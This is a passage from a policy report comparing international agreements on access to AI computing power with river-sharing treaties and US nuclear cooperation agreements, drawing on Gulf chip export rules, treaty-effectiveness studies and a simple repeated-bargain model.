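Europe had already begun to look for alternatives. On 3 June the European Commission had proposed a package of measures for chips, cloud computing and AI, with an estimated investment of €422 billion over ten years. One proposed law aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. The Commission had not confirmed where the money would come from, and only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control. The EU still relies on outside suppliers for 70% of its cloud computing. The package therefore offered little near-term protection against another cut-off, although in the 2030s it could give European states better alternatives if they lose access.

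Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control may increase American leverage in the short term but may also push allies to depend less on American AI.

Other developers noticed the order too. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, saying the government had asked for this. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the "voluntary" framework became compulsory in practice because companies had seen what could happen to a developer that displeased the government. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to secret standards and the lack of any recourse to the courts.

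That secrecy also affects foreign governments, because a state that buys access to American models cannot know what rules will govern the next model. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not release it. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear in October whether the framework barred developers from sharing models with other governments.

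The Atlantic Council proposes that the government publish its criteria for restricting a model, make a written finding of broad and continuing harm before issuing an emergency order, allow appeals, and let the order expire after thirty days unless the government produces new evidence. These rules would protect American companies and keep Congress informed, but they would give foreign governments no formal role. A state that had accepted safety commitments in return for access would therefore need to negotiate similar protections for itself.

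### Attacks on Gulf data centres

Recipients can also lose compute when a third party attacks data centres. In early March 2026, after American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS said that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). The strikes damaged buildings and disrupted their power supply. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the country's flagship data centre campus. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again.

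Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that in September AWS gave up trying to restore its damaged Bahrain region and one of its three UAE availability zones, which are groups of data centres. Customers had to move their work to other regions, and those who had kept data only in the destroyed UAE zone lost it. AWS expects customers to spread important work across several zones. A state that keeps government records or the weights of a national model in one place runs the same risk.

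The war has also weakened the economic case for building data centres in the Gulf. According to Just Security's analysis of the July rule, the UAE could connect a 100-megawatt data centre in around 22 months before the war, slightly faster than the two years typical in the United States. The analysis assumes that the war adds six months to construction, 10% to building costs other than computing equipment, and an annual insurance premium of 0.5% of the capital cost. A data centre in the UAE would then probably earn less than one in the United States. These assumptions are fairly cautious, since Amazon's damaged servers in the Gulf had been offline for about four months when the analysis appeared.

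During the war, Iran targeted American data centres in the Gulf to press the United States to accept a ceasefire. Some observers had expected these sites to give Washington a stronger reason to defend its Gulf partners. Supplier and recipient share the risk of an attack on a hosted data centre, because the supplier's company loses the buildings and the recipient loses the service. Remote access to chips in the supplier state would have avoided this risk, but it would have left the recipient more exposed to a cut-off like the one in June.

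### Other access programmes

Just Security expects Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to seek terms similar to those the UAE gained with its new status. Saudi Arabia has the strongest grievance, since Humain received the same allowance as G42 in November 2025 but the July rule gave it nothing. Each success would make it harder for Washington to demand new promises from the next state, which could point to easier terms elsewhere.

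Pax Silica is a US-led alliance that aims to build secure semiconductor supply chains and counter Chinese AI development. Its members include Japan, South Korea, the UK and Israel, and India joined at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Nolan describes the alliance as an attempt to tie partners to American AI infrastructure. In the terms of the table above, its main condition is alignment against China.

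The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, is mainly a sales programme. It invites groups of companies to propose packages of chips, data centre equipment, models and applications for foreign buyers, and the government can help with financing. The packages must include measures to secure the AI systems, so the sellers take on a duty that the recipient would have under a compute-for-safety agreement.

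Gulf investors have kept other options open by investing in French computing. MGX, the Emirati investment company whose chip licences BIS has promised to review favourably, has increased its stake in a Paris data centre project built around the French developer Mistral. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, has invested in the French quantum computing company Pasqal.

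## How far does computing power behave like a river?

The United States changed the terms of the Gulf's access to chips several times in eighteen months, mostly by deciding what to license. An upstream state rarely has that much freedom, because water flows downstream by default and stopping it usually requires a dam or canal that takes years to build and that the neighbour can see. Chips have to be sent, so a supplier state can withhold them by leaving a licence application unanswered.

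A compute agreement is easier to start than a river treaty but harder to rely on. A downstream state already receives water before it signs a treaty, and may see signing as giving some up. A recipient without chips gains from the first shipment but has little protection if shipments stop. In the Lake Lanoux case, the arbitrators discounted Spain's fear of dependence because France would have hurt itself by holding back the water. A chip supplier with other buyers waiting would lose very little by holding back chips.

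### Other suppliers and better algorithms

A river's course is fixed, so Pakistan cannot get the Indus from another neighbour. A state that needs computing power can change supplier or build its own industry. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) reports that China is putting close to $100 billion into domestic chips through a state fund, and that even close American allies have called for computing power that does not come from the United States. For now the alternatives are poor. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*.

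Better algorithms also reduce the supplier's leverage. Egan reports that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, two years after losing its supply, a state could use its existing chips to train a model that would have needed eight times as many chips when the supply stopped. The state would still fall behind the frontier, but safety commitments concern what a model can do, and the state could become able to train a model with a dangerous capability after leaving the agreement.

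Customers' ability to switch suppliers therefore makes a long agreement harder to enforce. It may help in the early years, because a supplier that wants to keep its customers has a reason to offer decent terms.

### How long a chip stays useful

Farmers use up their water and need more the next year, but chips keep working. How much a recipient needs the next shipment therefore depends on how quickly its old chips lose their value. Belfield's proposal for a Secure Chips Agreement assumes that chips lose their value within years or even months.

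Rental prices give mixed evidence on how quickly chips lose their value. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argued that newer chips were making older ones uneconomic to run. The hourly rent for Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, had fallen from over $8 at its peak to about $2.10 in December 2025. Then demand for AI outran supply, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found H100 rents up 40% in the spring of 2026. By 7 September the rent on one trading platform was $3.28, up from $2.69 a month before, according to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026).

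Chips also last longer than people in the debate tend to assume. According to Zeoli's *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (2026), Google was retiring its last P100 chips nine years after their launch, and Microsoft had dropped the V100 after eight, both for reasons other than chip failure. At one American supercomputing centre, staff had to replace fewer than 1% of the chips each year. The cloud company CoreWeave has signed contracts into 2029 for a type of chip that dates from 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

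A halt to new shipments would therefore hurt the recipient slowly, especially during a shortage, when even old chips earn money. This makes an agreement safer for the recipient to sign and harder for the supplier to enforce. A glut of new chips would increase the supplier's leverage, because the old ones would lose value faster.

### What a supplier cannot take back

An upstream state that delivers too much water one year can deliver less the next. A supplier cannot correct a transfer of model weights this way, because the recipient keeps the weights. The recipient also keeps any model it trained on the supplier's chips, even if the supplier ends the agreement, much as a farmer keeps the harvest after the canal runs dry.

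This makes agreements harder and affects their timing. Two states on a river can rely partly on reciprocity, with each year's delivery depending on how the other side behaved the year before. When an agreement involves model weights, the supplier has to check the recipient's security before it hands anything over.

### Legal claims and outside harm

A downstream state has some rights even without a treaty. The US Supreme Court recognised this in 1931, when New Jersey sued to stop New York diverting the Delaware. Justice Holmes accepted that New York had "the physical power to cut off all the water", but wrote that using that power to destroy the interests of downstream states could not be tolerated. International tribunals took a similar position, and the Lake Lanoux arbitrators held that a state could face sanctions for breaking off talks without justification. But no state has a recognised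 right to computing power, so a recipient has no legal minimum to fall back on if an agreement ends.

Chip negotiators avoid one obstacle that river negotiators can face, because they have no inherited rights to defend or overturn. On the Nile, Egypt claims more than 55% of the annual flow on the basis of past use, colonial-era treaties and present need. The upstream states reject this claim, and Criddle and Fox-Decent report that Egypt and Sudan have stayed out of the framework agreement that the basin's states negotiated in 2010.

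Agreement on AI safety is harder to reach than agreement on river pollution because the harm can affect more countries. In 1986 a chemical spill from a Sandoz plant turned the Rhine red and killed wildlife for hundreds of miles. The damage ran down the river, so most of the governments with a reason to act were neighbours, and European states agreed a convention on shared waters in 1992. Someone who misuses an AI model can do harm in any country with an internet connection, so two states could agree on safeguards that suit them both and still leave much of the risk with states that had no say.

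### Where the likeness holds

A compute deal resembles a river treaty more in its politics than in the physical properties of the resource. In both, the weaker side starts at a disadvantage it cannot change soon, because of geography in the case of rivers and decades of industrial investment elsewhere in the case of computing power.

Both also require large investments that are worth little if the supply stops. India and Pakistan relied on their 1960 treaty when they built dams and canals, largely with World Bank finance. Egan describes the Emirati plan of May 2025 as a five-gigawatt campus with imports of 500,000 advanced chips a year. The 35,000 chips approved for G42 could fill about a fiftieth of that campus. Once a state has paid for land, power stations and cables on that scale, the other side can demand better terms, a problem known as hold-up.

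The two sides can also produce more together than apart. The Indus works increased the total water available for farms and power. The United States has chips but struggles to supply enough electricity for data centres, while Gulf states have energy and capital. The gain is probably smaller than the gain from a good dam site, though. Lokshin found that production costs differ little between countries, which suggests that an American company could often build elsewhere without losing much.

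The cause of harm is hard to trace with both rivers and AI. When Mexico complained in 1894 that American farmers were draining the Rio Grande, the US Secretary of State answered that drought was to blame. Leaks of AI know-how produce similar arguments. Egan reports that many people believe the Chinese company DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's work for its R1 model, perhaps by training on an OpenAI model's outputs and perhaps through conversations at Silicon Valley parties. A government that wanted to punish a leak would first have to establish which of these had happened, if either had.

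Finally, some of a government's own citizens may want it to break the agreement, and its promise depends on its willingness to disappoint them. In September 2020 Mexico owed the United States more than 300,000 acre-feet (about 370 million cubic metres) of water under their 1944 treaty. Thousands of pecan farmers seized the La Boquilla dam and closed its valves to keep the water for their orchards. The Mexican government sent the National Guard to retake the dam, and a protester, Yesica Silva, died in the clashes. American AI developers that cannot get enough chips are in a similar position to the farmers, since they could have used the chips that go to the Gulf.

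### Which form of access is most like a river?

Some forms of access to computing power behave much more like a river than others. The table ranks the four forms from most to least river-like and adds transferred weights for contrast.

| Form of access | What the supplier can take back | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Remote use of chips in the supplier state | All future use, in any amount | Models it has trained and downloaded |
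| Requests to a finished model | All future use | Past answers |
| Data centre run by the supplier's company | Operation of the chips, unless the host seizes the site | Land, building and power supply |
| Exported chips | Future shipments and technical support | Chips that may work for seven years or more |
| Transferred weights | Nothing | The model |

Remote use of chips is the form of computing power most like a river because the supplier can reduce it as well as cut it off. The two states could agree on a number of chip-hours a month and reduce it by a tenth in a shortage, as river states do with water. A chip-hour on a named type of chip is also a stable unit. A finished model is harder to measure because the developer can change it from one day to the next, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's guardrails.

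Exported chips would rank higher in the table if the supplier could limit or disable them remotely, but the tools for that are not ready, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The forms of access that are easiest for the supplier to reduce also leave the recipient most exposed, so a state that can afford its own chips will probably ask for chips instead.

### The case for the nuclear supply agreement

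Reactors and their fuel share most of the properties that separate chips from water. A supplier must choose to send them, they last for years, a buyer can look for another supplier, and misuse can threaten distant states that are not part of the deal. In return, the recipient gives, among other things, promises about its conduct. This makes the American "123 agreement", named after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, a serious alternative to the river treaty as a template.

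The United States must conclude a nuclear cooperation agreement with a country before exporting reactors or reactor fuel to it. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) sets out the conditions. A recipient without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, meaning inspection and accounting by the IAEA, on all its nuclear material, and must guarantee permanent safeguards on whatever it receives. It may not use the supplies for any military purpose, and it needs American consent to pass them on, enrich the uranium or reprocess spent fuel. If it explodes a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement, the United States can demand the supplies back, together with any plutonium or enriched uranium it made with them.

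That last clause is useful for compute because it attaches conditions to the product as well as the equipment. A similar chip agreement would also cover models the recipient trained on imported chips. The published terms of the Gulf deals barely address those models.

The law also sets out in advance when supply must stop. The president has to halt nuclear exports if, for example, a recipient seriously violates its safeguards or the agreement itself. He can waive the cut-off, but Congress then has sixty days to overrule him. Foreign users of Fable and Mythos had no such list of conditions in June 2026. Most 123 agreements run for thirty years, but each export still needs its own licence or other authorisation, so the supplier keeps control of each shipment.

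The UAE has already accepted strict terms of this kind. In its 2009 agreement, it gave up enrichment and reprocessing and accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors access to more sites, including undeclared ones. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance* notes that such agreements do not normally stop a recipient from getting enrichment technology from someone else. The UAE's promise closed that gap and shows that a Gulf state will accept real limits in return for a technology it wants.

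### Where the nuclear template falls short

AI Frontiers objects that AI has no counterpart to enriched uranium. Inspectors can learn most of what matters about a stock of uranium by measuring its size and enrichment, but counting chips shows them only how much computing a state could do, not what it is computing. A right to demand the return of supplies would also achieve little against a state that had copied a model's weights.

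Suppliers can also weaken nuclear conditions for a favoured buyer. In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a 123 agreement that does not require the Additional Protocol. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), which opposes the deal, a separate safeguards agreement strengthens inspection only at sites where the two countries work together and appears to give inspectors no right to visit undeclared sites. The 123 agreement could allow Saudi Arabia to host uranium enrichment after a two-year study. Press reports describe an American-run "black box" plant that would keep the technology from Saudi staff. The association warns that Saudi Arabia could seize the plant if relations broke down. A data centre run by an American company in the Gulf carries the same risk.

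Supporters argue that Russia or China would otherwise supply Saudi Arabia with nuclear technology under fewer safeguards. The association doubts this, since neither has supplied enrichment technology so far. Egan similarly argues that supplying American chips can crowd out China's influence. According to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), the agreement was likely to enter into force in December 2026. On 1 December, Zengerle's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026) reported that the agreement's opponents in the Senate expected a vote on blocking it within days. Congress received the agreement's text and two confidential side letters, whereas the July 2026 rule on chips for the UAE took effect without public comment.

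### What rivers add

A 123 agreement binds the recipient far more tightly than the supplier. Kerr and Nikitin explain that it authorises cooperation without guaranteeing that any will happen. China signed one in 1985, but Congress blocked export licences until the president certified that China would use the supplies peacefully. Congress also suspended cooperation after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, and the agreement could not be implemented until March 1998.

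One-sided terms can also stop a rival from joining. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, failed partly for this reason. Hatz cites research concluding that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

River treaties often specify how much water the upstream state must deliver, as the 1906 and 1944 treaties between the United States and Mexico do. The 1944 treaty also gave the two countries a joint commission for negotiating supplementary agreements, called minutes, when conditions change. A chip agreement based only on nuclear practice would allow the UAE to buy chips in return for its safeguards. A river-style clause would require the United States to provide a stated number of chips or chip-hours each year and to consult the UAE before providing less.

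## Do river treaties change what states do?

A clause obliging the United States to deliver a stated number of chips is useful only if signing it changes what governments do. River treaties can be used to check whether agreements have this effect, because there are hundreds of them and researchers have recorded both their terms and the disputes that followed. On the whole, states with treaties cooperate a little more over water, and those with detailed treaties have fewer armed disputes than those with less detailed ones. Studies differ on which clauses are responsible, and none fully rules out that friendly states simply sign more treaties.

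### Detailed treaties and bare ones

Tir and Stinnett (2012), in *Weathering climate change*, followed the states that signed 315 river treaties between 1950 and 2002. For each pair of states and each year after signing, they recorded whether a militarised dispute began, meaning that one state threatened, displayed or used force against the other. They counted how many of four features the pair's latest treaty had: monitoring of the river, a procedure for settling disputes, enforcement provisions, and an intergovernmental body to run the agreement. Their main model covers 6,620 of these pair-years and controls for water scarcity, trade, alliances, distance and relative power.

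Compared with a treaty that had none of the four features, a treaty with one was 23% less likely to have a dispute start in a given year. The reduction was 42% with two features, 58% with three and 71% with all four. Severe water scarcity raised the probability of a dispute by 40% compared with abundant water, so on these estimates two features would be enough to offset it.

The evidence for the 71% figure is thin. Only 7% of the treaties signed between 1950 and 2000 had an enforcement provision, so at most 7% could have had all four features. The estimate is mostly extrapolated from treaties with fewer features. Tir and Stinnett also gave every feature the same weight, so their results cannot show which feature accounts for the effect.

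Tir and Stinnett included disputes that did not concern water, on the theory that quarrels over a river spoil relations in general. Brochmann and Gleditsch (2012), in *Shared Rivers and Conflict*, give a reason to be careful with that theory. Three earlier studies had found more low-level conflict between states that share rivers, but Brochmann and Gleditsch, using fuller data and a better control for how easily neighbours come into conflict, argued that the link was spurious. Tir and Stinnett's results did hold when they added controls for shared borders and the size of the two states.

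Tir and Stinnett also concluded that institutions help most where water is scarcest. A treaty with all four features cut the probability of a dispute by 56% under severe scarcity and by 37% where water was abundant. But the term in their model that captures this difference was far from statistically significant, so the pattern could easily be due to chance.

A treaty also needs officials who can carry it out. In *International agreement design and the moderating role of domestic bureaucratic quality*, Karreth and Tir (2018) found that detailed treaties were far less effective when their members had weak bureaucracies. They found this for every clause they examined.

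### Which clauses do best?

Mitchell and Zawahri (2015), in *The effectiveness of treaty design in addressing water disputes*, examined diplomatic disagreements over particular rivers and the content of the treaties between the states involved. Provisions for exchanging information and for enforcement worked best, making disagreements less likely to turn military and negotiations more likely to resolve them. Enforcement provisions also made states more likely to comply with the settlements they reached. States that belonged to river basin organisations had more militarised disputes and were less open to settlement by a third party, but they more often reached agreement when they negotiated peacefully. One gap in this evidence is that researchers were still collecting data on such disagreements for Asia, Africa and parts of Europe.

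Dinar, Katz and colleagues (2014; journal version 2015), in *Climate Change, Conflict, and Cooperation*, tested a longer list of clauses against a different outcome, the average score of events about water quantity after a pair of states signed a treaty. The scores come from a database that rates water-related events between states from −7 for war to +7 for a voluntary union of two countries, and the average gives extra weight to extreme events. Of 221 pairs between 1948 and 2001, 141 had at least one event, and the regression covers only those. The database recorded no water wars in those years, and minor official exchanges were the most common kind of event, so the scores mostly reflect everyday diplomacy.

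Pairs with enforcement provisions scored about 30 points, or about half a standard deviation, higher than similar pairs without them. Clauses that give each side a reason to stay in, such as payments, shared benefits or links to other issues, had an effect of the same size. Clauses for adapting to drought and flood added about 19 points, though this result was only weakly significant. Pairs with clauses for resolving conflicts scored about 19 points lower.

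| Clause | Mitchell and Zawahri: disagreements over rivers | Dinar and colleagues (2014): water events |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Among the best | More cooperation |
| Information exchange | Among the best | Not tested separately |
| Monitoring | Not among the best | No clear effect |
| Joint commission or basin organisation | More militarised disputes, but more negotiated agreements | No clear effect |
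| Conflict resolution | Not among the best | Less cooperation |
| Payments, shared benefits or links to other issues | Not tested | More cooperation |
| Adapting to drought and flood | Not tested | Somewhat more cooperation |

Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Tir and Stinnett count sharing river data as monitoring, while Mitchell and Zawahri treat information exchange as a separate clause and find that it matters more. The result for commissions in the 2014 paper means little, because 96% of the pairs had a commission, which left almost none to compare them with. Tir and Stinnett found an intergovernmental body in only 35% of treaties. Enforcement appears in 7% of Tir and Stinnett's treaties but covers 43% of the pairs in the 2014 paper. This gap may partly reflect the 2014 paper's narrower focus on water quantity, but the two teams may also have counted different things as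 enforcement. These differences make it risky to treat the two studies' findings as confirming each other.

In *The Effectiveness of Joint Basin Institutions in Managing International Water Disputes*, Zawahri, Schmeier and McCracken (2025) consider the research on what makes joint institutions effective still inconclusive. They argue for data exchange, advance notice of projects, and procedures for resolving conflicts. Conflict resolution procedures did poorly in the 2014 regression, perhaps because of who signs such clauses.

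### Fixed shares and flexible ones

Dinar and colleagues also looked at how treaties divide the water, and concluded in a 2014 paper that only rules that are both specific and flexible help cooperation. A percentage of the flow is both, since each state's volume rises and falls with the river. A fixed quantity is too rigid to qualify, and a promise to consult is too vague.

Their numbers support a weaker conclusion. In the model with all controls, a flexible rule lowered the score by 27 points and a specific rule lowered it by 62. A percentage rule, which is both flexible and specific, gained 68 points but also took both penalties, so it ended about 20 points below a treaty with no allocation rule. Percentages look better than fixed amounts or vague promises, but the data do not show that adding a percentage rule to a treaty without an allocation rule improves relations.

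Dinar and colleagues think states may write allocation rules mainly where they expect trouble over water quantity, which would make the rules look harmful even if they were not. But the rules can also cause trouble. McCracken and colleagues, who catalogued allocation clauses without testing their effects, point to the Nile agreements of 1929 and 1959, whose water shares the upstream states still dispute.

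### States with and without treaties

The studies of clauses mostly compare one treaty with another. Testing whether a treaty helps at all requires a comparison with states that share a river without one. Brochmann (2012), in *Signing River Treaties*, examined every international basin from 1948 to 1999 and found that pairs of states cooperated more over water after signing a treaty, with the strongest effect in the years just after. The analysis included no measure of water scarcity or variability.

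In *Climate Change and Water Variability*, Dinar, Katz and colleagues (2016) extended the period to 2008 and added rainfall variability. They split the record of each pair of states that signed a treaty into the years before and after the first one, and excluded the signing from the cooperative events so that it wouldn't count as an effect of the treaty. The average event score was nearly identical with and without a treaty, at 1.64 and 1.69. After they controlled for other factors, the estimated effect of a treaty on cooperation was positive in all four versions of their model, but it was significant in only two, even at the loose 10% level.

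The number of treaties had a more consistent effect, which was positive and significant in all four versions. Dinar and colleagues suggest that a first treaty is often too general to achieve much but prepares the ground for more specific ones. The causation could also run the other way, since states that cooperate well have more occasions to sign further treaties. The models explained at most about 15% of the variation in how pairs of states got along.

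Nearly 80% of the 1,599 observations had no recorded event, so Dinar and colleagues had to leave them out. The absence of events might mean that a treaty was working smoothly, or that the two governments had no interest in the river.

Dinar and colleagues also report earlier work by Brochmann and Hensel, which found that treaties do not prevent states from making competing claims to a river. A treaty on the subject of the claim does make states less likely to use force and much more likely to negotiate, though it does not guarantee that the talks will succeed.

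The event data in these studies stop in 2008. Turgul and colleagues (2024) found that conflicts over shared water have become slightly more common since 2000, mostly over quantity and over infrastructure that one state builds without its neighbours' agreement, while the growth of joint institutions has slowed.

### A study that used language models

*Effective Modes of Transboundary Water-Related Cooperation*, the newest large study, extends the record to 2019 and covers more than 2,000 cases of conflict and cooperation over shared water since 1951. Pan, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, described the work in February 2026 on the website of KTH, a technical university in Stockholm. The researchers used a language model to sort short event descriptions into six kinds of cooperation, including basin agreements, shared data and coordinated hydropower. They then trained a random forest,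 a statistical model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict how many water conflicts a country would have in five years. Finally, they simulated the effect of pairing every conflict with a given kind of cooperation.

No single kind of cooperation was enough. The best combination was basin agreements, joint planning and joint rules for allocating water, which prevented about 1.11 conflicts over five years (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.90). Pan reports weaker effects in poor regions under severe water stress. This fits Karreth and Tir's finding about weak bureaucracies better than Tir and Stinnett's view that institutions help most where water is scarce.

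The method may exaggerate the benefits. According to the supplement *Evaluation of Water-related Cooperation Modes*, one of the variables used to predict the number of conflicts records whether an event was a conflict or a kind of cooperation. Because each event recorded as a conflict adds to that number, some of the simulated benefit may come from relabelling conflicts as cooperation. That would explain why six very different kinds of cooperation received similar scores for preventing conflict, from −0.78 to −0.89.

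The sorting was also least reliable for basin agreements, which matter most for treaties among the six categories. *Inter-Coder Reliability Tests Process* reports inter-coder agreement of only 0.583 for basin agreements, compared with 0.808 for coordinated hydropower.

### The selection problem

States choose whether to sign treaties, and their reasons for signing may also affect how they get along afterwards. Suppose 100 pairs of neighbours are friendly and 100 are hostile. Each friendly pair has a 10% chance of a dispute and each hostile pair a 40% chance, and treaties make no difference to either. If 80 of the friendly pairs sign treaties and only 20 of the hostile ones do, the expected dispute rate is 16% for pairs with treaties and 34% for pairs without. Treaties would appear to cut disputes by more than half even though they had no effect.

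The real data show some of this pattern. In the 2016 paper by Dinar and colleagues, 66% of the observations with a treaty involved military allies, compared with 51% of those without. Pairs of states with treaties were also slightly more democratic on average.

Selection can work in the other direction too. Two states that expect to quarrel have more reason to write a procedure for settling quarrels, so the procedure and the quarrels appear together in the data. Dinar and colleagues suggest this is why conflict resolution clauses did badly in their 2014 paper. It could also explain why Mitchell and Zawahri found more militarised disputes among members of basin organisations. Enforcement clauses may have the opposite bias, because a government that already intends to comply loses little by accepting penalties for breaking the treaty.

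Researchers usually control for factors that might influence both the treaty and the relationship, such as alliances, trade or past conflict, but this helps only with those they can measure. In a 2014 study, Dinar and colleagues controlled for each pair of states' history of military disputes but thought this might not be enough.

The 2016 paper partly compares the same states before and after signing, which removes some of the lasting differences between pairs. But the regressions pool all the pairs, so they also compare states that signed with states that never did. Governments may also sign when relations are already improving, in which case cooperation would have risen anyway. Brochmann finds the strongest effect in the years just after signing, which could reflect either the new treaty or the good relations that led to it.

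Tir and Stinnett make the most direct attempt to deal with the problem. They cite their own earlier research with colleagues, which found that past conflict between two states predicted neither whether they signed a river treaty nor how detailed it was, but that scarce water led states to sign treaties and to write more institutions into them. If detailed treaties are more common in difficult places, a simple comparison would understate their benefits. Tir and Stinnett also used two-stage models, which jointly estimate whether states sign an agreement and what happens afterwards. They report that treaty design still had an independent effect, but give no figures from these models. Such models work best when some factor affects whether states sign but has no other effect on conflict, and it is hard to think of one for two states on the same river.

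This evidence makes it unlikely that friendship between the signatories explains the whole effect of detailed treaties, but it does not show how much of the 71% reduction the treaties caused.

### What river data cannot show about compute

The states in these studies share a river, and many share a border, whereas the United States and the UAE are thousands of kilometres apart. Distance was one of the strongest influences in Tir and Stinnett's model, where an increase of one standard deviation lowered the probability of a militarised dispute by 90%. Two states so far apart would be unlikely to threaten each other with force even without an agreement. A chip supplier's aim also differs from peace, because it wants the recipient to secure its data centres and keep its promises about AI. Mitchell and Zawahri's finding on compliance comes closest to that aim, but it concerns settlements of river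 disputes.

Rivers also change slowly. Dinar and colleagues measured the variability of rainfall over a century and averaged relations between each pair of states over as much as fifty years. The adaptability clauses in the treaties they studied were written for droughts and floods, whose patterns engineers can partly estimate from past records. A compute agreement would have to cope with algorithmic progress that halves the compute needed for a given model about every eight months, and the river data don't show whether a treaty can handle change that fast.

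The largest gap is that few river treaties make supply depend on conduct in another field, as a compute-for-safety agreement would. The closest category in the data covers payments, shared benefits and links to other issues. It applied to 24% of the pairs in the 2014 paper and had a clear positive effect. Examples include Lesotho's treaty with South Africa and the 1998 agreement on the Syr Darya, which trade water or its storage for money or fuel. Because the category combines these trades with every other kind of linkage, its estimate cannot show whether a state would keep a promise about AI testing in order to keep receiving chips.

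## When does a state that can cut off supply keep its side of the bargain?

Where river data are lacking, a simple model of a repeated bargain can show what affects a state's willingness to keep such a promise.

### The arithmetic of a repeated bargain

Suppose a supplier state and a recipient state make the same exchange every year. The supplier grants access to compute, which lowers its own payoff by 3 and raises the recipient's by 10, in arbitrary units. The recipient keeps its safety commitments, which lowers its own payoff by 4 and raises the supplier's by 8. In a year when both keep their side of the bargain, the recipient gains 10 − 4 = 6 and the supplier gains 8 − 3 = 5.

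Either side could do better for one year by cheating. A recipient that takes the chips and drops its safety work gains 10 instead of 6, and a supplier that withholds the chips while the recipient does the safety work gains 8 instead of 5. Only the prospect of losing the gains from cooperation in later years gives them a reason not to cheat.

The importance of that prospect depends on how much weight a government puts on next year's gains. The weight is a number between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a gain of 10 counts as 9 today if it comes next year, and as 8.1 if it comes the year after. Impatience lowers the weight, and so does any chance that the deal will end regardless of what the government does.

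If a breach ends the deal for good, a recipient that breaches gains 4 now and loses 6 in every later year. If each year counts *w* times as much as the year before, those losses are worth 6*w*/(1 − *w*) today, which is at least 4 when *w* is at least 4/10 = 0.4. The same calculation gives a minimum *w* of 3/8 = 0.375 for the supplier.

A party with an outside option loses less when the deal ends, so it needs a higher weight. If *v* is the yearly value of what a party receives, *c* the cost of keeping its side and *o* its outside option, it complies when

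weight ≥ *c*/(*v* − *o*).

The table applies this reasoning to the recipient, changing one condition at a time.

| Situation | Calculation | Weight the recipient needs |
|---|---|---|
| No outside option | 4/10 | 0.4 |
| A rival offers access worth 5, without conditions | 4/(10 − 5) | 0.8 |
| The rival's offer is worth 6 | 4/(10 − 6) = 1 | Impossible |
| Compliance costs 7 instead of 4 | 7/10 | 0.7 |
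| A breach ends the deal for one year only | 4/6 | 0.67 |
| A breach goes unpunished for two years | √0.4 | 0.63 |

A rival offer worth 6 a year makes compliance impossible because the recipient gains exactly 6 a year by honouring the deal, so it would lose nothing if the deal ended. The same is true without a rival if the recipient would keep something worth 6 a year that the supplier cannot withdraw, such as a copied model.

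Exported chips fall between these cases because they lose value gradually. If the old chips are still worth 8 in the first year after a cut-off, 4 in the second and nothing after that, the recipient needs a weight of about 0.64 instead of 0.4.

Meeting these thresholds makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If each government expects the other to cheat, cheating is the better choice at any weight. The model also assumes that both sides can see a breach and agree that it is one.

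### Two states, each upstream on one river

The 1944 treaty between the United States and Mexico resembles this model because each state is upstream of the other on one river. The United States must deliver 1.5 million acre-feet (about 1.85 billion cubic metres) of Colorado water to Mexico in a normal year. Mexico controls six tributaries of the lower Rio Grande, and the treaty's text, *Utilization of Waters of the Colorado and Tijuana Rivers* (1946), gives the United States a third of their flow, which must average at least 350,000 acre-feet a year over five years.

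The United States has generally delivered the water it owes Mexico, but Mexico has missed its target in several cycles since 1994, according to the Congressional Research Service's *1944 U.S.-Mexico Water Treaty* (2026). Yet Mexico seems to have more to lose from a breakdown, since the United States delivers more than four times as much water as it is owed. In the cycle that ended in October 2025, Mexico delivered 884,861 acre-feet, just over half of what it owed, according to *Mexico Deliveries*, a page kept by the two states' joint International Boundary and Water Commission. Mexico must repay the missing 865,139 acre-feet by October 2030.

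Complying with a water treaty becomes harder for the upstream state in a drought. *Rethinking How the United States and Mexico Share the Colorado River* (Kuhn, Castle and colleagues, 2026) points out that a treaty requiring a fixed volume of water puts the whole burden of a shrinking river on the upstream state. The Conchos, the main Mexican tributary of the Rio Grande, now carries 63% less water than it would without dams and irrigation. In a dry year, every acre-foot that Mexico sends north comes from farms and cities that are already short of water.

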